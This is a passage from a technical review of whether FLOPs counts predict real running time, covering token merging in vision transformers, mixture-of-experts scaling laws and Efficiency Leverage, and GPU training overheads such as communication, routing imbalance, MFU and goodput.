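Two studies from late 2026 reach opposite results on token reduction in vision transformers, a method that speeds up the model by merging or dropping tokens as the image passes through its layers.

Cha, Yoon and Lee (2026), in *Later Is Better*, compared two token-merging schedules for a 12-layer model. One merges eight tokens in every layer, and the other merges few tokens early and many late. They adjusted the second to use no more FLOPs than the first (3.15 billion against 3.20 billion). Both took 54.6 milliseconds to process a batch of 64 images. On a larger model the times were 167.0 and 167.5 milliseconds, a difference of 0.3%.

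The match is close because the two schedules differ only in the sizes of their operations. In every layer, both run the same merging step and the same matrix multiplications the same number of times. Each schedule also fixes the number of tokens in advance, so all 64 images have the same shape at any given layer and the GPU can process them together.

FLOPs match running time less closely when the baseline is the model without merging, because merging itself adds work. FLOPs fell by 25%, but running time fell by 19% on the smaller model and 21% on the larger one.

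Trędowicz, Tabor and Struski (2026), in *Calibrate to the Clock, Not to FLOPs*, worked out when a reduction step pays for itself. Let κ₀ be the fixed time the step takes however many tokens it removes, κ₁ the extra time per removed token, and S the time that each removed token saves in the rest of the network. Removing r tokens saves time only if S is larger than κ₁ and

r > κ₀ / (S − κ₁)

Merging tokens saves less time towards the end of the network, because fewer layers remain to benefit. On a GH200, a fast data-centre GPU, with 32 images per batch, one merging step in the small model took 84–100% as long as a full layer with no tokens removed, and most of that time was fixed. The model has 12 layers and 197 tokens. If a layer's time is proportional to its number of tokens, a merge that takes 0.9 times as long as a full layer has to remove about 15 tokens to break even in the first layer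 and about 68 in the tenth. Merging eight tokens per layer would lose time at every layer.

Their measurements agree with this. In the same setting, 54 of 66 published configurations ran slower than the unreduced model, although they cut its MACs by up to 2.7 times. Trędowicz and colleagues also compared a well-known method that merges tokens in every layer with their own schedule, which drops tokens in just two steps. Both used 42–43% fewer MACs than the full model. With batches of 32, the merging method ran at 0.59 times the speed of the full model and their schedule at 1.30 times. With batches of 256, the figures were 1.05 and 1.36.

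The two studies are compatible. Cha and colleagues compared schedules with the same number of merging steps, so the fixed overhead cancelled out. Their set-up was also far slower, processing 954 images per second with the unreduced small model, compared with 17,001 on the GH200 at batch 32. On slow hardware, fixed overhead takes up a smaller share of the running time.

Trędowicz and colleagues also built schedules by minimising MACs instead of measured time. The table shows how many times faster their time-based schedules ran than MAC-based schedules with the same number of MACs. The models are listed from smallest to largest.

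| Model | Batches of 256 | Batches of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 1.22 | 2.16 |
| DeiT-B | 1.13 | 1.60 |
| MAE ViT-B | 1.09 | 1.45 |
| MAE ViT-L | 1.07 | 1.22 |
| MAE ViT-H | 1.04 | 1.07 |

The choice of measure hardly matters for the largest model, but for the smallest model with small batches, schedules with the same MACs differ in speed by more than a factor of two.

### Conditions for using FLOPs as a proxy

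FLOPs are a safe proxy for running time when the models run the same kinds of operations, in the same number of steps, on the same hardware and software. The operations must also be large enough that the time spent launching them is a small part of the total, which usually means a large model or a large batch. The bytes moved must fall along with the FLOPs, unless arithmetic limits the speed. The patch-size comparison and the two merging schedules come close to meeting all these conditions.

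Even then, the size of the claimed saving matters. Going from 128 to 129 tokens added 6.5–9.3% to a layer's time in most of the models Trędowicz and colleagues tested, so a FLOPs difference of a few percent is not evidence of a difference in time. A 1.6-fold error in predicting time from FLOPs would not erase an 84-fold saving, but it might erase a 25% saving. Conditional computation usually fails to meet the first condition, because routers and gates add operations that the dense baseline lacks.

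## How much training compute does sparsity save at equal quality?

Sparsity saves training compute only if a sparse model takes less compute to train than a dense model of the same quality, because any developer can reduce compute by training a smaller dense model and accepting worse results. Researchers usually measure quality by the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token.

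### Three dense baselines

As with DeepSeekMoE, the compute saving depends on whether the dense baseline has the same active parameters, the same total parameters or the same quality as the MoE model, and this choice can change the result twentyfold. Ling-mini-beta, a test model from the Ling team, has 17.5 billion parameters, uses 0.855 billion of them for each token, and performs about as well as a dense model with 6.1 billion. The table uses active parameters as a stand-in for FLOPs.

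| Dense baseline | Its parameters | Its arithmetic per token, relative to the MoE model | Weights the MoE model stores, relative to the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal active parameters | 0.855bn | 1.0 times | 20 times |
| Equal quality | 6.1bn | 7.1 times | 2.9 times |
| Equal total parameters | 17.5bn | 20 times | 1.0 times |

Measuring how much training compute sparsity saves requires comparing an MoE model with a dense model of equal quality. A comparison at equal active parameters shows how much quality the extra stored weights add, and a comparison at equal total parameters shows how much quality the MoE model loses by running only some of its weights.

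### Efficiency Leverage

Tian and colleagues, who make up the Ling team, based a measure on the equal-quality comparison. They define the Efficiency Leverage (EL) of an MoE design as

EL = C_dense / C_moe

where C_moe is the compute the MoE design needs to reach a given loss and C_dense is the compute a dense design needs to reach the same loss. An EL of 2 means that the MoE design needs half as much. A design here is a family of models with the same expert settings, which developers scale up by adding layers and width. EL therefore compares two curves of loss against compute, and each curve should show the best that its design can do.

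For this reason the team first looked for the best training settings for each kind of model. MoE models did better with larger batches, because each expert learns from only some of the tokens in a batch. They also did better with less arithmetic per token and more data. According to the team's fitted formulas, the best use of 10²⁰ FLOPs is 4.6 billion FLOPs per token for 22 billion tokens with a dense model, and 3.0 billion FLOPs per token for 34 billion tokens with an MoE model. An earlier study trained all its models on the same amount of text and found that the MoE advantage shrank with scale. Tian and colleagues attribute that result to training the MoE models on too little data.

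They then trained over 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters, on budgets from 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, changing one feature of the MoE layer at a time. When they enlarged the pool of experts at constant FLOPs per token, the models with the lowest activation ratio, 0.8%, had the lowest loss at every budget. EL also grew with the budget.

Tian and colleagues found that loss was lowest when each expert's inner layer was about a sixth as wide as the token's vector. This corresponds to a granularity, G, of around 12, where G is twice the width of the token's vector divided by the inner width of an expert. Wider experts were better when the router spread tokens unevenly. Varying attention's share of FLOPs between 20% and 50% made little difference. A single shared expert was best at large compute budgets.

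### The fitted law

Tian and colleagues combined these results in one formula:

EL = Â^(a + d log C + β log G + γ (log G)²)

Here C is the compute budget, and Â is the activation ratio plus a fitted constant, 0.0163. The published definition of Â has one more constant, but its fitted value is so large that it has no effect. The other fitted values are a = 1.23, d = −0.0761, β = −0.117 and γ = 0.0167.

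Â is less than 1 for any sparse design, so EL exceeds 1 when the exponent is negative, as it is at all the budgets tested. The term d log C makes the exponent more negative as the budget grows, so larger training runs gain more from sparsity. The paper's text describes d as positive, but the gain grows with budget only if d is negative, as it is in the paper's table. The two terms in G form a parabola that is best at a moderate expert size. Because Â cannot fall below 0.0163, each further cut in the activation ratio brings a smaller gain.

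The paper does not give the bases of the logarithms. Base 10 for C and base 2 for G reproduce its main prediction, an EL above 7 at 10²² FLOPs with A = 3.1% and G = 12. They also put the best G at 11.3, close to the 12 found in the experiments. With these bases and G = 12, the formula gives the following values of EL:

| Activation ratio | 10¹⁸ FLOPs | 10²⁰ FLOPs | 10²² FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
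| 3.1% | 2.9 | 4.5 | 7.2 |
| 0.8% | 3.6 | 6.4 | 11.2 |
| Limit as the ratio approaches zero | 4.1 | 7.7 | 14.5 |

Lowering the activation ratio from 12.5% to 3.1%, or from 3.1% to 0.8%, takes about four times as many experts. At 10²² FLOPs, the first reduction doubles the training compute saved, and the second raises it by about another 55%.

Tian and colleagues fitted the formula to designs with an EL below 6, and it predicted the designs above 6 well. The last column is still an extrapolation, since 10²² FLOPs is over 30 times their largest experimental budget.

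### The test with Ling-mini-beta

To check the prediction at that scale, Tian and colleagues trained Ling-mini-beta and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. Each layer of Ling-mini-beta runs 12 of its 384 routed experts plus one shared expert, so its activation ratio is 3.4%. (The model is named MoE-mini in the 2026 ICLR version of the paper.) By their formulas, a trillion tokens is several times the optimum for both models, so the amount of data did not obviously favour either.

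The dense model learned faster at first, and the MoE model, Ling-mini-beta, caught up late in training. In a much shorter run, the dense model would have been better and the saving smaller. Over the last 100 billion tokens, the two losses differed by about 0.01. Tian and colleagues report a lower final loss for Ling-mini-beta in their introduction, but they write in their results that it can "nearly match" the dense model, which suggests it finished slightly behind.

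In *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026) fitted a formula for loss to MoE models they trained at Amazon. By that formula, a model that has seen a trillion tokens would need about 18% more tokens to lower its loss by 0.01. Their training data were different, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a 0.01 difference in loss could account for only a small part of a sevenfold saving.

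The way the team counted compute makes a larger difference. Their figure of "over 7x" matches the ratio of active parameters, 6.11 / 0.855 = 7.1. But their own definition of compute includes comparing queries with keys in attention, which uses no weights. Their formula for this step is 4 × sequence length × vector width, in FLOPs per token and layer. For sequences of 8,192 tokens, which both models support, the totals per token are:

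| | FLOPs from weights | FLOPs from comparing queries with keys | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ling-mini-beta | 1.7bn | 1.3bn | 3.1bn |
| Dense model | 12.2bn | 3.8bn | 16.0bn |

The ratio of the totals is 5.2, and it would be 5.9 with the 4,096-token sequences the team used in its other experiments. The test therefore supports a five- to sixfold saving in the unit the law uses, somewhat less than the sevenfold saving the law predicts.

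Tian and colleagues state that they measure cost only in theoretical FLOPs. They do not report how long either model took to train, so it is unclear how much sooner the MoE model would finish.

### Equal loss and equal ability

The MoE model Ling-mini-beta averaged 45.5 on more than 30 benchmarks, against 44.0 for the dense model. The gaps on some individual benchmarks were much larger and went in both directions. Ling-mini-beta was 16 points ahead on HumanEval-Plus, a programming test, and 12 points behind on BIG-Bench Hard (35.7 against 48.0), a set of difficult tasks that often require several steps of reasoning.

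In *Parameters vs FLOPs*, Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) trained dense and MoE models of many sizes and compared those with the same loss on the pretraining data. On tests of language understanding, common sense and factual knowledge, the number of errors depended on the loss and not on sparsity. On reading comprehension tests, sparser models made more errors than denser ones with the same loss.

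Abnar and colleagues suggest that such tasks need more reasoning and that sparser models do worse on them because they do less computation per token, though they say this needs further analysis. In a follow-up experiment, models wrote out intermediate steps before answering, which adds computation. MoE models gained more from this than dense models with a similar number of active parameters, which is consistent with the explanation but doesn't confirm it.

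The Ling results are mixed. Ling-mini-beta's low score on BIG-Bench Hard is consistent with the results of Abnar and colleagues, but the model beat the dense model on another logic test, Multi-LogiEval (61.3 against 55.6), and on both parts of RACE, a reading comprehension test. The gap may depend more on the particular task than on a general category such as reasoning. Either way, the compute saving measured at equal loss may be larger or smaller on the task a developer cares about.

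### Weights that cost nothing

The lowest activation ratio had the lowest loss in all of the Ling team's comparisons, partly because the team counted only FLOPs. Adding experts didn't change the FLOPs per token, so the extra storage they needed wasn't counted.

The widest models in the activation-ratio experiment had 22 layers, vectors of 1,280 numbers and experts with an inner width of 1,280. An expert with three matrices of that size has 4.9 million weights. With two routed experts and one shared expert per layer, the whole model has about 0.41 billion weights outside its vocabulary tables. With 256 routed experts, it has 27.9 billion, or 68 times as many, but by the team's measure both models use the same compute per token.

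Ling-mini-beta's extra storage is more moderate because its baseline is a dense model of equal quality. Measured by active parameters, it needs about a seventh of the baseline's arithmetic, but it holds 2.9 times as many weights. In training, the ratio of 2.9 also applies to the gradients and to the two running averages that the team's optimiser, AdamW, keeps for every weight. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on whether a developer is short of arithmetic or of memory, and EL measures only the arithmetic.

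Like the Ling team, Abnar and colleagues found that sparser models had lower loss at a fixed FLOPs budget when the total number of parameters could grow. They state that this holds when memory and communication overheads are ignored. When they held the total number of parameters fixed, loss fell to a minimum and then rose as sparsity increased.

This happens because a sparser model of fixed size has fewer active parameters, so it does less arithmetic per token. The same compute budget then allows more training tokens, but the model has less capacity to process each one. For small models, the lost capacity soon outweighs the benefit of the extra data. The best sparsity rose with total parameters and compute budget, and approached 100% for the largest models.

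### Equal total parameters

Li, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource*, asked whether an MoE model can beat a dense one with the same total parameters, training compute and data. They trained nearly 200 models with about 2 billion parameters and over 50 with about 7 billion. Before comparing the two types, they searched for a good arrangement of experts and layers and tuned the shape of the dense models. They define activation rate as the share of parameters, rather than experts, that run.

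The table gives results for the 2-billion-parameter models, all trained with a budget of about 9.1 × 10²⁰ FLOPs except the dense model in the last row. Quality is measured in bits per character, so lower is better. The figures for the dense models were calculated from the differences that Li and colleagues report.

| Model | Share of parameters active | Training tokens | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|---|
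| MoE | 8.7% | 541bn | 0.5048 |
| MoE | 15% | 375bn | 0.4896 |
| MoE | 20% | 299bn | 0.4857 |
| MoE | 35% | 180bn | 0.4892 |
| MoE | 51% | 129bn | 0.4933 |
| Dense | 100% | 65bn | 0.4921 |
| Dense, 1.8 times the compute | 100% | 114bn | 0.4808 |

MoE models beat the dense model with equal compute when roughly 15% to 48% of their parameters were active, and did best at about 20%. The sparsest model did clearly worse than the dense one, although it was trained on eight times as many tokens. So a low activation ratio is not an advantage in itself once the extra storage is counted.

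Li and colleagues included the dense model with more compute because MoE training usually runs at a smaller fraction of the hardware's peak speed. The best MoE model did not match that dense model's quality. It performed about as well as a dense model with 1.4 times its compute, based on logarithmic interpolation between the two dense models. This Efficiency Leverage of 1.4, measured when neither model may store more weights than the other, is much smaller than the five to seven reported for Ling-mini-beta. The figures are not strictly comparable, because Ling-mini-beta was a larger training run on different data and the Ling law predicts that the saving grows with the budget. But part of the difference arises because Ling-mini-beta has 2.9 times as many weights as the dense model it was compared with.

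The saving also depends on having more training text. At a 20% activation rate, the MoE model needed 4.6 times as many tokens as the dense model to use the same compute. To make the data equal as well, Li and colleagues trained 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter MoE models repeatedly on the smaller set of text that the dense models had seen. The loss was only slightly worse than with new text, and the MoE models still beat dense models trained with the same compute.

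The benchmark results are less favourable to repeated data than the loss was. After fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter MoE model trained on new text beat a dense model with 1.9 times its compute on 12 of 16 benchmarks. The version trained on repeated text scored 24.6 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 32.9 for the version trained on new text and 31.3 for the dense model. On MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, it scored 48.9, against 35.6 and 36.0 respectively. A model that sees fewer distinct documents would be expected to know fewer facts, but this did not show up in the loss.

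Li and colleagues found that the best activation rate was about 20% for models with 2, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and they conclude that it does not depend on model size. Abnar and colleagues found that it does. Li and colleagues think the larger models in Abnar's study were undertrained, since each run used 10²⁰ FLOPs for models of up to 30 billion parameters. They accept that the optimum may shift for models well beyond 7 billion parameters. Their data also cannot rule out a gradual shift, because their models cover only a threefold range of sizes and the results between 17% and 20% active differ by less than 0.002 bits per character.

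The disagreement matters for the largest models. DeepSeek-V3 uses 5.5% of its parameters per token and A.X K2 uses 4.8%. If 20% were best at every size, a denser MoE model with the same total parameters could outperform either one. If Abnar and colleagues are right, very large models should be this sparse. The developers of both models may also have been limited more by compute than by memory, in which case a fixed parameter count was not their constraint.

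### Scaling laws from 2026

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many small training runs, that predicts the loss of larger ones. Two scaling laws from 2026 include the stored weights in different ways.

Wan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization*, trained more than 670 MoE models on budgets from 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. They argue that a fair comparison must state FLOPs per token, active parameters and total parameters together, since in an MoE model any of them can change without the others. Three of their models with almost the same FLOPs per token had between 5.28 and 10.02 billion total parameters. They write that picking the one with the lowest loss is valid at that level of compute but ignores how much storage each model needs.

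Wan and colleagues' models always chose 8 of 288 experts, with one more always running. Loss was close to its minimum when the model stored 18 to 25 weights for each active one, so 4% to 5.6% of its parameters were active. This is consistent with the Ling team's finding that the lowest activation ratio is best. With the number of experts fixed, storing more weights per active one requires moving arithmetic from attention and dense layers into the experts, and past a certain point the rest of the model becomes too small. For a given number of active parameters, a model at 18 stores 28% fewer weights than one at 25, so a developer can save that much memory with almost no increase in loss. Wan and colleagues trained no dense baseline, so their results do not show how much an MoE model saves over a dense one.

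Sarkar and colleagues extended a formula that Abnar and colleagues had proposed:

loss = a / N^α + b / D^β + c / (1 − S)^λ + j / ((1 − S)^δ N^γ G^η) + e

N is the total number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and S is the share of parameters that do not run for a given token. G again measures how finely the layer is divided into experts, but here it is the width of an ordinary dense feed-forward layer divided by the width of one expert. Some constants share letters with those in the Ling team's law but have different values. The first two terms shrink as the model and the data grow. The next two are penalties for sparsity, and the one containing G shrinks when the model is larger or the experts are finer. However far the model and the data grow, the loss stays above e + c / (1 − S)^λ, which is about 0.50 for a dense model and higher for a sparse one.

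The compute budget is C = 6 (1 − S) N D, since only active parameters count. Sparsity therefore reduces the compute needed to train each stored weight, and the formula balances this saving against the two penalties. With the published constants, G = 4 and a budget of 10²² FLOPs, the formula gives a best size of about 12 billion parameters when half are active. When 2% are active at the same budget, the best size is ten times as large, about 120 billion, and the loss is about 0.11 lower.

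Sarkar and colleagues found that, under a FLOPs budget, loss kept falling as sparsity increased, up to the sparsest models they tested, which had about 98% of parameters inactive. They expect the penalties to outweigh the gains at some point before 100%. Within the range they tested, a FLOPs-based scaling law therefore favors making the model as sparse as possible, as does the Ling team's law.

A best sparsity level appeared when they replaced the FLOPs budget with a GPU-time budget. They estimated how many FLOPs a cluster of 32 GPUs could complete in five days with each model. Beyond 96% sparsity, the cluster could not finish the 3.3 × 10²¹ FLOPs that the FLOPs-based plan required. The best model for the cluster was less sparse than the FLOPs-based choice, and its predicted loss was 0.031 lower. On 512 GPUs, they estimated that the sparsest model would take 1.7 times as long per FLOP as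 the least sparse one.

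## Does a saving in FLOPs become a saving in training time?

MoE models usually train at fewer FLOPs per second than dense models, so their saving in time is smaller than their saving in FLOPs. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, a report on the training software of the Allen Institute for AI, write the relation as a product of two ratios:

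GPU-hours (MoE) / GPU-hours (dense) = [FLOPs (MoE) / FLOPs (dense)] × [speed (dense) / speed (MoE)]

A comparison of training time requires the MoE and dense models to reach the same quality. If the MoE model needs half the FLOPs but completes only half as many per GPU-hour, it saves no time.

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a technical report from June 2026, gives figures for both FLOPs and training time. It describes a reasoning model built on MAI-Base-1, an MoE model with 35 billion active parameters and about a trillion in total. To choose the design, the developers computed the same efficiency measure twice, first using FLOPs and then using training time.

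### Efficiency gain

The benefit of a new design often shrinks as models grow, so Microsoft AI compares designs at several sizes. The team first trains a ladder of baseline models that share one design and see the same number of training tokens per active parameter. It then fits a curve to their results:

L = f(C) = A C^(−α) + E

L is the loss, C is the cost of training, and E is the loss that would remain however long training went on. A and α set how high the curve starts and how fast it falls. Next, the team trains a candidate design, which reaches a loss L′ at a cost C′. The curve, read backwards, gives the cost at which the baseline would have reached the same loss. The efficiency gain (EG) is that cost divided by the candidate's:

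EG = f⁻¹(L′) / C′

An EG of 1.3 means that the baseline would have to spend 30% more than the candidate did.

A model can need fewer FLOPs than the baseline to reach a given loss and still take longer to train. Suppose the baseline's loss is L = 1 + 1/√C, where C is training compute in units of 10²⁰ FLOPs. With 100 units, the baseline reaches a loss of 1.10 and a candidate model reaches 1.09. The baseline would need 123 units to reach 1.09, because 1/√123 is about 0.09, so the candidate's EG in FLOPs is 1.23. Now suppose each unit takes the baseline one hour and the candidate an hour and a half. The baseline would reach 1.09 in 123 hours and the candidate in 150, so the candidate's EG in time is 123/150, or 0.82.

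EG has the same form as the Ling team's Efficiency Leverage, but its baseline is the developer's current MoE design instead of a dense model. An EG of 1 therefore means no improvement on that design, whatever the saving over a dense model. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the same ladder and ratio, with cost in FLOPs.

### Two layouts

MAI-Base-1 has an MoE layer that uses 8 of 512 experts in every second block and dense feed-forward layers in the others. Microsoft AI compared this layout with two versions of the more common one, which puts an MoE layer in every block. It chose the sizes to keep the ratio of total to active parameters about the same. It ran the comparison on ladder models with 0.4 to 2.6 billion active parameters and measured quality as the loss on nearly 40 private test sets, with half the weight on code.

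| MoE in every layer | EG in FLOPs | EG in time |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 384 experts | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| 7 of 384 experts, plus one shared expert | 1.03 | 0.82 |

The baseline in both rows is the alternating layout, with an EG of about 1. Without a shared expert, MoE in every layer does worse than the baseline on both measures. With a shared expert, it is 3% better by FLOPs but takes 1.22 times (1/0.82) as long to reach the same loss. The developers kept the alternating layout.

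Dividing EG in time by EG in FLOPs gives the relative speed of the two designs, which is 0.78 for the first version and 0.80 for the second. MoE in every layer therefore completed its FLOPs about a fifth more slowly. The ratio is almost the same for code, mathematics and the other test categories, because speed does not depend on the test set. At that speed, a design needs an EG in FLOPs of at least 1.25 to break even on time. The alternating layout probably completes its FLOPs faster because it has half as many MoE layers, so each token is sent to experts on other chips half as often.

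Microsoft AI measured an EG in FLOPs of about 1.19 with 512 experts and 1.35 with 1,024, relative to a pool of 256. Counting only FLOPs favours the largest pool, as with the Ling team's scaling law, but Microsoft AI chose 512 experts to balance quality against efficiency in training and in use.

### Where the time goes

Matrix multiplications take up about 70% of training time for Llama 3 405B, a dense model, but under 50% for DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, according to NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026). Much of the remaining time in MoE training is spent on work that a FLOPs count leaves out.

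The largest overhead is often the exchange of tokens and results between GPUs, which every MoE layer needs in both the forward and backward passes. If developers spread the experts over G GPUs without regard to which tokens use them, only about 1/G of the experts a token uses are on the same GPU as the token.

Gulhane, Anthony and Millidge (2026), in *Expert Coupling in MoE Pretraining*, timed these exchanges in a 12-layer model with 128 experts per layer, on machines with eight MI300X GPUs each. The table gives the share of each training step spent on the exchanges, including time waiting for other GPUs.

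| Experts used per token | Group of 8 GPUs (one machine) | Group of 32 GPUs (four machines) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.5% | 44.8% |
| 6 | 24.0% | 60.4% |

Using six experts instead of two triples the number of vectors to send. The larger group takes longer because most vectors then have to cross the network between machines, which is much slower than the links within a machine.

The same model can therefore have different bottlenecks on different hardware. NVIDIA trained DeepSeek-V3 using groups of 64 GPUs. On H100 systems, where fast links join eight GPUs, each group spans eight machines, and exchanging data between the GPUs would take nearly half of each step with standard software. On GB200 systems, fast links join 72 GPUs, so all 64 can communicate over them. The main bottleneck there was the time the host processor needs to launch operations.

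Uneven load adds waiting time. If one GPU receives 30% more tokens than the average, the experts' computation takes 30% longer for the whole group, though the FLOPs are the same. *Fine-grained MoE Load Balancing with Linear Programming* (2025) reports that the load is most uneven early in training and changes considerably from one small batch to the next. Penalties for imbalance do not always help. Tao and colleagues found that a router can learn to reduce the penalty while the imbalance grows.

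Published speed tests usually leave out the slowdown caused by an uneven spread of tokens across experts. NVIDIA forces an even spread of tokens in its benchmarks, and Tao and colleagues assign tokens to experts at random. Both choices make training look faster than it would be with a learned router.

Splitting a layer into experts also turns one large matrix multiplication into many small ones. Tao and colleagues give the example of a layer that uses 4 of 64 experts per token. It does as much arithmetic per token as a dense layer four experts wide, but a batch of tokens will normally use all 64 experts, so the GPU has to read 16 times as many weights from memory. With enough tokens per expert, the reading time becomes small next to the arithmetic, and the MoE layer can approach the dense layer's speed. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) reports measurements of this slowdown on an H200 GPU. Even with tokens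 perfectly balanced across experts, adding experts eventually lowered the number of FLOPs per second because each expert had too little work.

Routing also takes time, because the program has to score the experts, sort the tokens by destination and put the results back in order. NVIDIA puts routing time at about 9% of a layer's running time, even after optimisation.

Training time also depends on the total number of parameters. After each step, the GPUs have to combine their gradients and update every weight, however few tokens used it. In a dense model this work grows in step with the arithmetic, but in an MoE model it grows with the size of the expert pool. Storing more weights also leaves less memory for intermediate results, and the usual remedy is to discard these results and recalculate them in the backward pass. When Tao and colleagues did this in every block, peak memory fell by about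 a quarter and throughput by about a fifth.

### The cost of a larger pool of experts

In *EMO*, Jin, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured the combined effect of these overheads on training time when only the number of experts changes. Their models always used eight experts per token, so the FLOPs per step stayed the same as the pool grew from 8 experts to 128. On 32 H200 GPUs, a training step took 1.08 times as long with 128 experts as with 8 for a model with 1.1 billion active parameters, and 1.72 times as long for one with 4 billion.

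If the Ling team's MoE model lost as much speed as Jin's models did, its five- to sixfold saving in FLOPs would shrink to a saving of between three and five and a half times in training time, which is still substantial. This estimate is rough, because the Ling team's dense model is larger than its MoE model and would run at its own speed.

To avoid part of the slowdown, Jin and colleagues started training with 8 experts and doubled the pool four times. Over 1.92 trillion tokens, this took 10% fewer GPU-hours than training with 128 experts throughout. The final loss was higher, at 1.017 against 0.994, although the two models did about equally well on most benchmarks.

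The 10% saving is at equal tokens, not equal loss. Late in training, even a small reduction in loss can take many more tokens, as Sarkar and colleagues' formula implied for Ling-mini-beta. If the same holds here, a model with 128 experts from the start could have matched the loss of 1.017 well before the end of its training, and in less time than the growing model took. Measuring the efficiency gain in time, which compares how long each method needs to reach the same loss, would settle the question.

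### Utilisation and goodput

Model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) measures how much of the hardware's arithmetic speed a training run uses. For each GPU,

MFU = FLOPs per step / (step time × peak rate)

To calculate model FLOPs utilization (MFU), Microsoft AI counts the FLOPs used for matrix multiplications and attention, but not those spent recalculating discarded results. The step time includes everything from loading the data to updating the weights. The final MAI-Base-1 run had an MFU of about 20%, or about 500 trillion useful FLOPs per second on each GB200 GPU, compared with a peak of 2.5 quadrillion.

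*Piper* (2026) splits MFU into two factors: how close the GPU comes to its peak rate while computing, and the share of the step it spends computing. MFU cannot exceed the second factor. In Gulhane's slowest configuration, the exchanges took 60.4% of the step, so MFU could not exceed 40% even if the GPU ran at its peak rate the rest of the time.

MFU figures from different reports are hard to compare. GPUs run 8-bit arithmetic faster than 16-bit, but Microsoft AI and Tao and colleagues both divide by the 16-bit peak even when much of the arithmetic is 8-bit. NVIDIA trained DeepSeek-V3 at 857 trillion FLOPs per second per GB200 GPU with 16-bit numbers and at 1,048 trillion with an 8-bit format. Using Microsoft AI's peak rate, the MFU is 34% and 42%, respectively.

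NVIDIA's model FLOPs utilization (MFU) was about twice that of MAI-Base-1, but the conditions differed. NVIDIA used 256 GPUs and forced balanced routing, whereas Microsoft AI used 8,192 GPUs and real routing. Microsoft AI also accepted a lower MFU so that repeated runs would produce bit-for-bit identical models.

A high MFU is not evidence of a good design, because MFU corresponds only to the speed term in the formula at the start of this section and leaves out how many FLOPs the model needs. A dense model often has a higher MFU than an MoE model because it does more of the arithmetic that GPUs do well, but it may still take longer to reach the same quality.

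MFU describes a run that is working normally, but long runs also lose time to failures. Goodput is a run's ideal duration divided by its actual duration. Microsoft AI reports a goodput of 90.0% for the main training of MAI-Base-1, with 51 hours of overhead. The run therefore lasted about 510 hours, or three weeks, instead of the ideal 459 hours.

The largest part of the overhead, 18 hours, came from periods when training ran below its normal speed, for instance because of a degraded network or memory pressure. The run made no steps for another 14 hours and spent 6.5 hours repeating steps after a restart from a saved copy.

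The two figures fit the size of the run. With 34.7 billion active parameters, 30 trillion tokens and six FLOPs per weight and token, training takes 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. At peak rate, 8,192 GPUs could execute 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOPs in 459 hours, so the run used 18% of the peak. The reported 20% is slightly higher, at least partly because it includes attention's comparisons of queries with keys, which involve no weights and so are missing from the per-weight estimate. After overhead, the cluster delivered about 18% (20% × 90%) of its peak arithmetic over the whole run.

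Goodput affects how long a training run takes, but it largely cancels out in a comparison of two designs on the same cluster, unless one fails more often. Uneven routing can cause such failures, because an overloaded expert needs more memory than expected. To prevent this, Microsoft AI's software can process an expert's tokens in several rounds of limited size.

### Are FLOPs fairer to new designs?

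Microsoft AI measures time too, but uses FLOPs for most of its comparisons because established designs have benefited from years of software optimisation that a new design lacks. Measured time would therefore favour the older design even if the new one could become faster with the same effort. Comparing FLOPs treats the designs as if engineers had optimised them equally well.

The development of MAI-Base-1 supports this. Its fourth generation increased the number of experts from 192 to 512 and the number used per token from four to eight, and compressed the tokens' vectors before sending them. EG in FLOPs, measured relative to the second generation, rose from 1.40 in the third generation to 1.69 in the fourth, an improvement of 21%. But MFU fell from 22% to 16% when the engineers first ran the new design on the existing software. Multiplying the two changes gives 1.21 × 16/22, or 0.88, so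 the fourth generation was initially less efficient than the third in training time. After the engineers improved the software, MFU was 20%, and the same calculation gives 1.10.

A team that judged by the first timing would have rejected a design that later proved better. The calculation is approximate because the number of GPUs doubled between the two generations, which may explain part of the drop in MFU.

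Smaller experiments show the same effect. In *Dense vs Sparse Pretraining at Tiny Scale* (2026), an MoE model on one GPU trained at 43,000 to 48,000 tokens per second with simple code for sending tokens to experts, and at 61,000 with better code. A dense model with the same number of active parameters trained at 58,000. Gulhane and colleagues made training steps up to 1.41 times as fast on groups of GPUs by placing experts that tokens often use together on the same GPU, and by moving tokens in advance to where their next experts probably were. They did not change which experts the router chose, so the FLOPs stayed the same.

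Better software cannot remove every slowdown, however. An MoE layer has more weights to read than a dense layer with the same FLOPs, and some tokens will always need experts on another GPU. *FLAME-MoE* (2025) reports that MoE models still completed fewer FLOPs per second than dense ones after its developers had chosen the best way to spread the work over eight GPUs. If a design inherently needs more communication, a FLOPs count misses a lasting disadvantage as well as any that better software could remove.

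One way to tell the two apart is to see how much of the gap remains once engineers have worked on both designs. Tao and colleagues compared their older training software, built for dense models, with a version redesigned for MoE, enlarging the pool of experts while keeping the active parameters nearly constant. Training slowed with the older software but stayed fairly close to the dense model's speed with the new version. On models from 13 billion to 1.2 trillion total parameters, the new software ran at an MFU of 34% to 40%, with no steady decline as the active share fell from 12% to 5%. These runs used random routing and differed in batch size and number format, so they show what the software can reach under favourable conditions.

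The gap between FLOPs and time is also smaller for designs without routers. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) compared transformer variants without experts, using recorded training time in place of FLOPs. The variants that grow the model still saved time at equal loss, and the saving increased with the budget.

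## Do gates and skipped neurons save time on real hardware?

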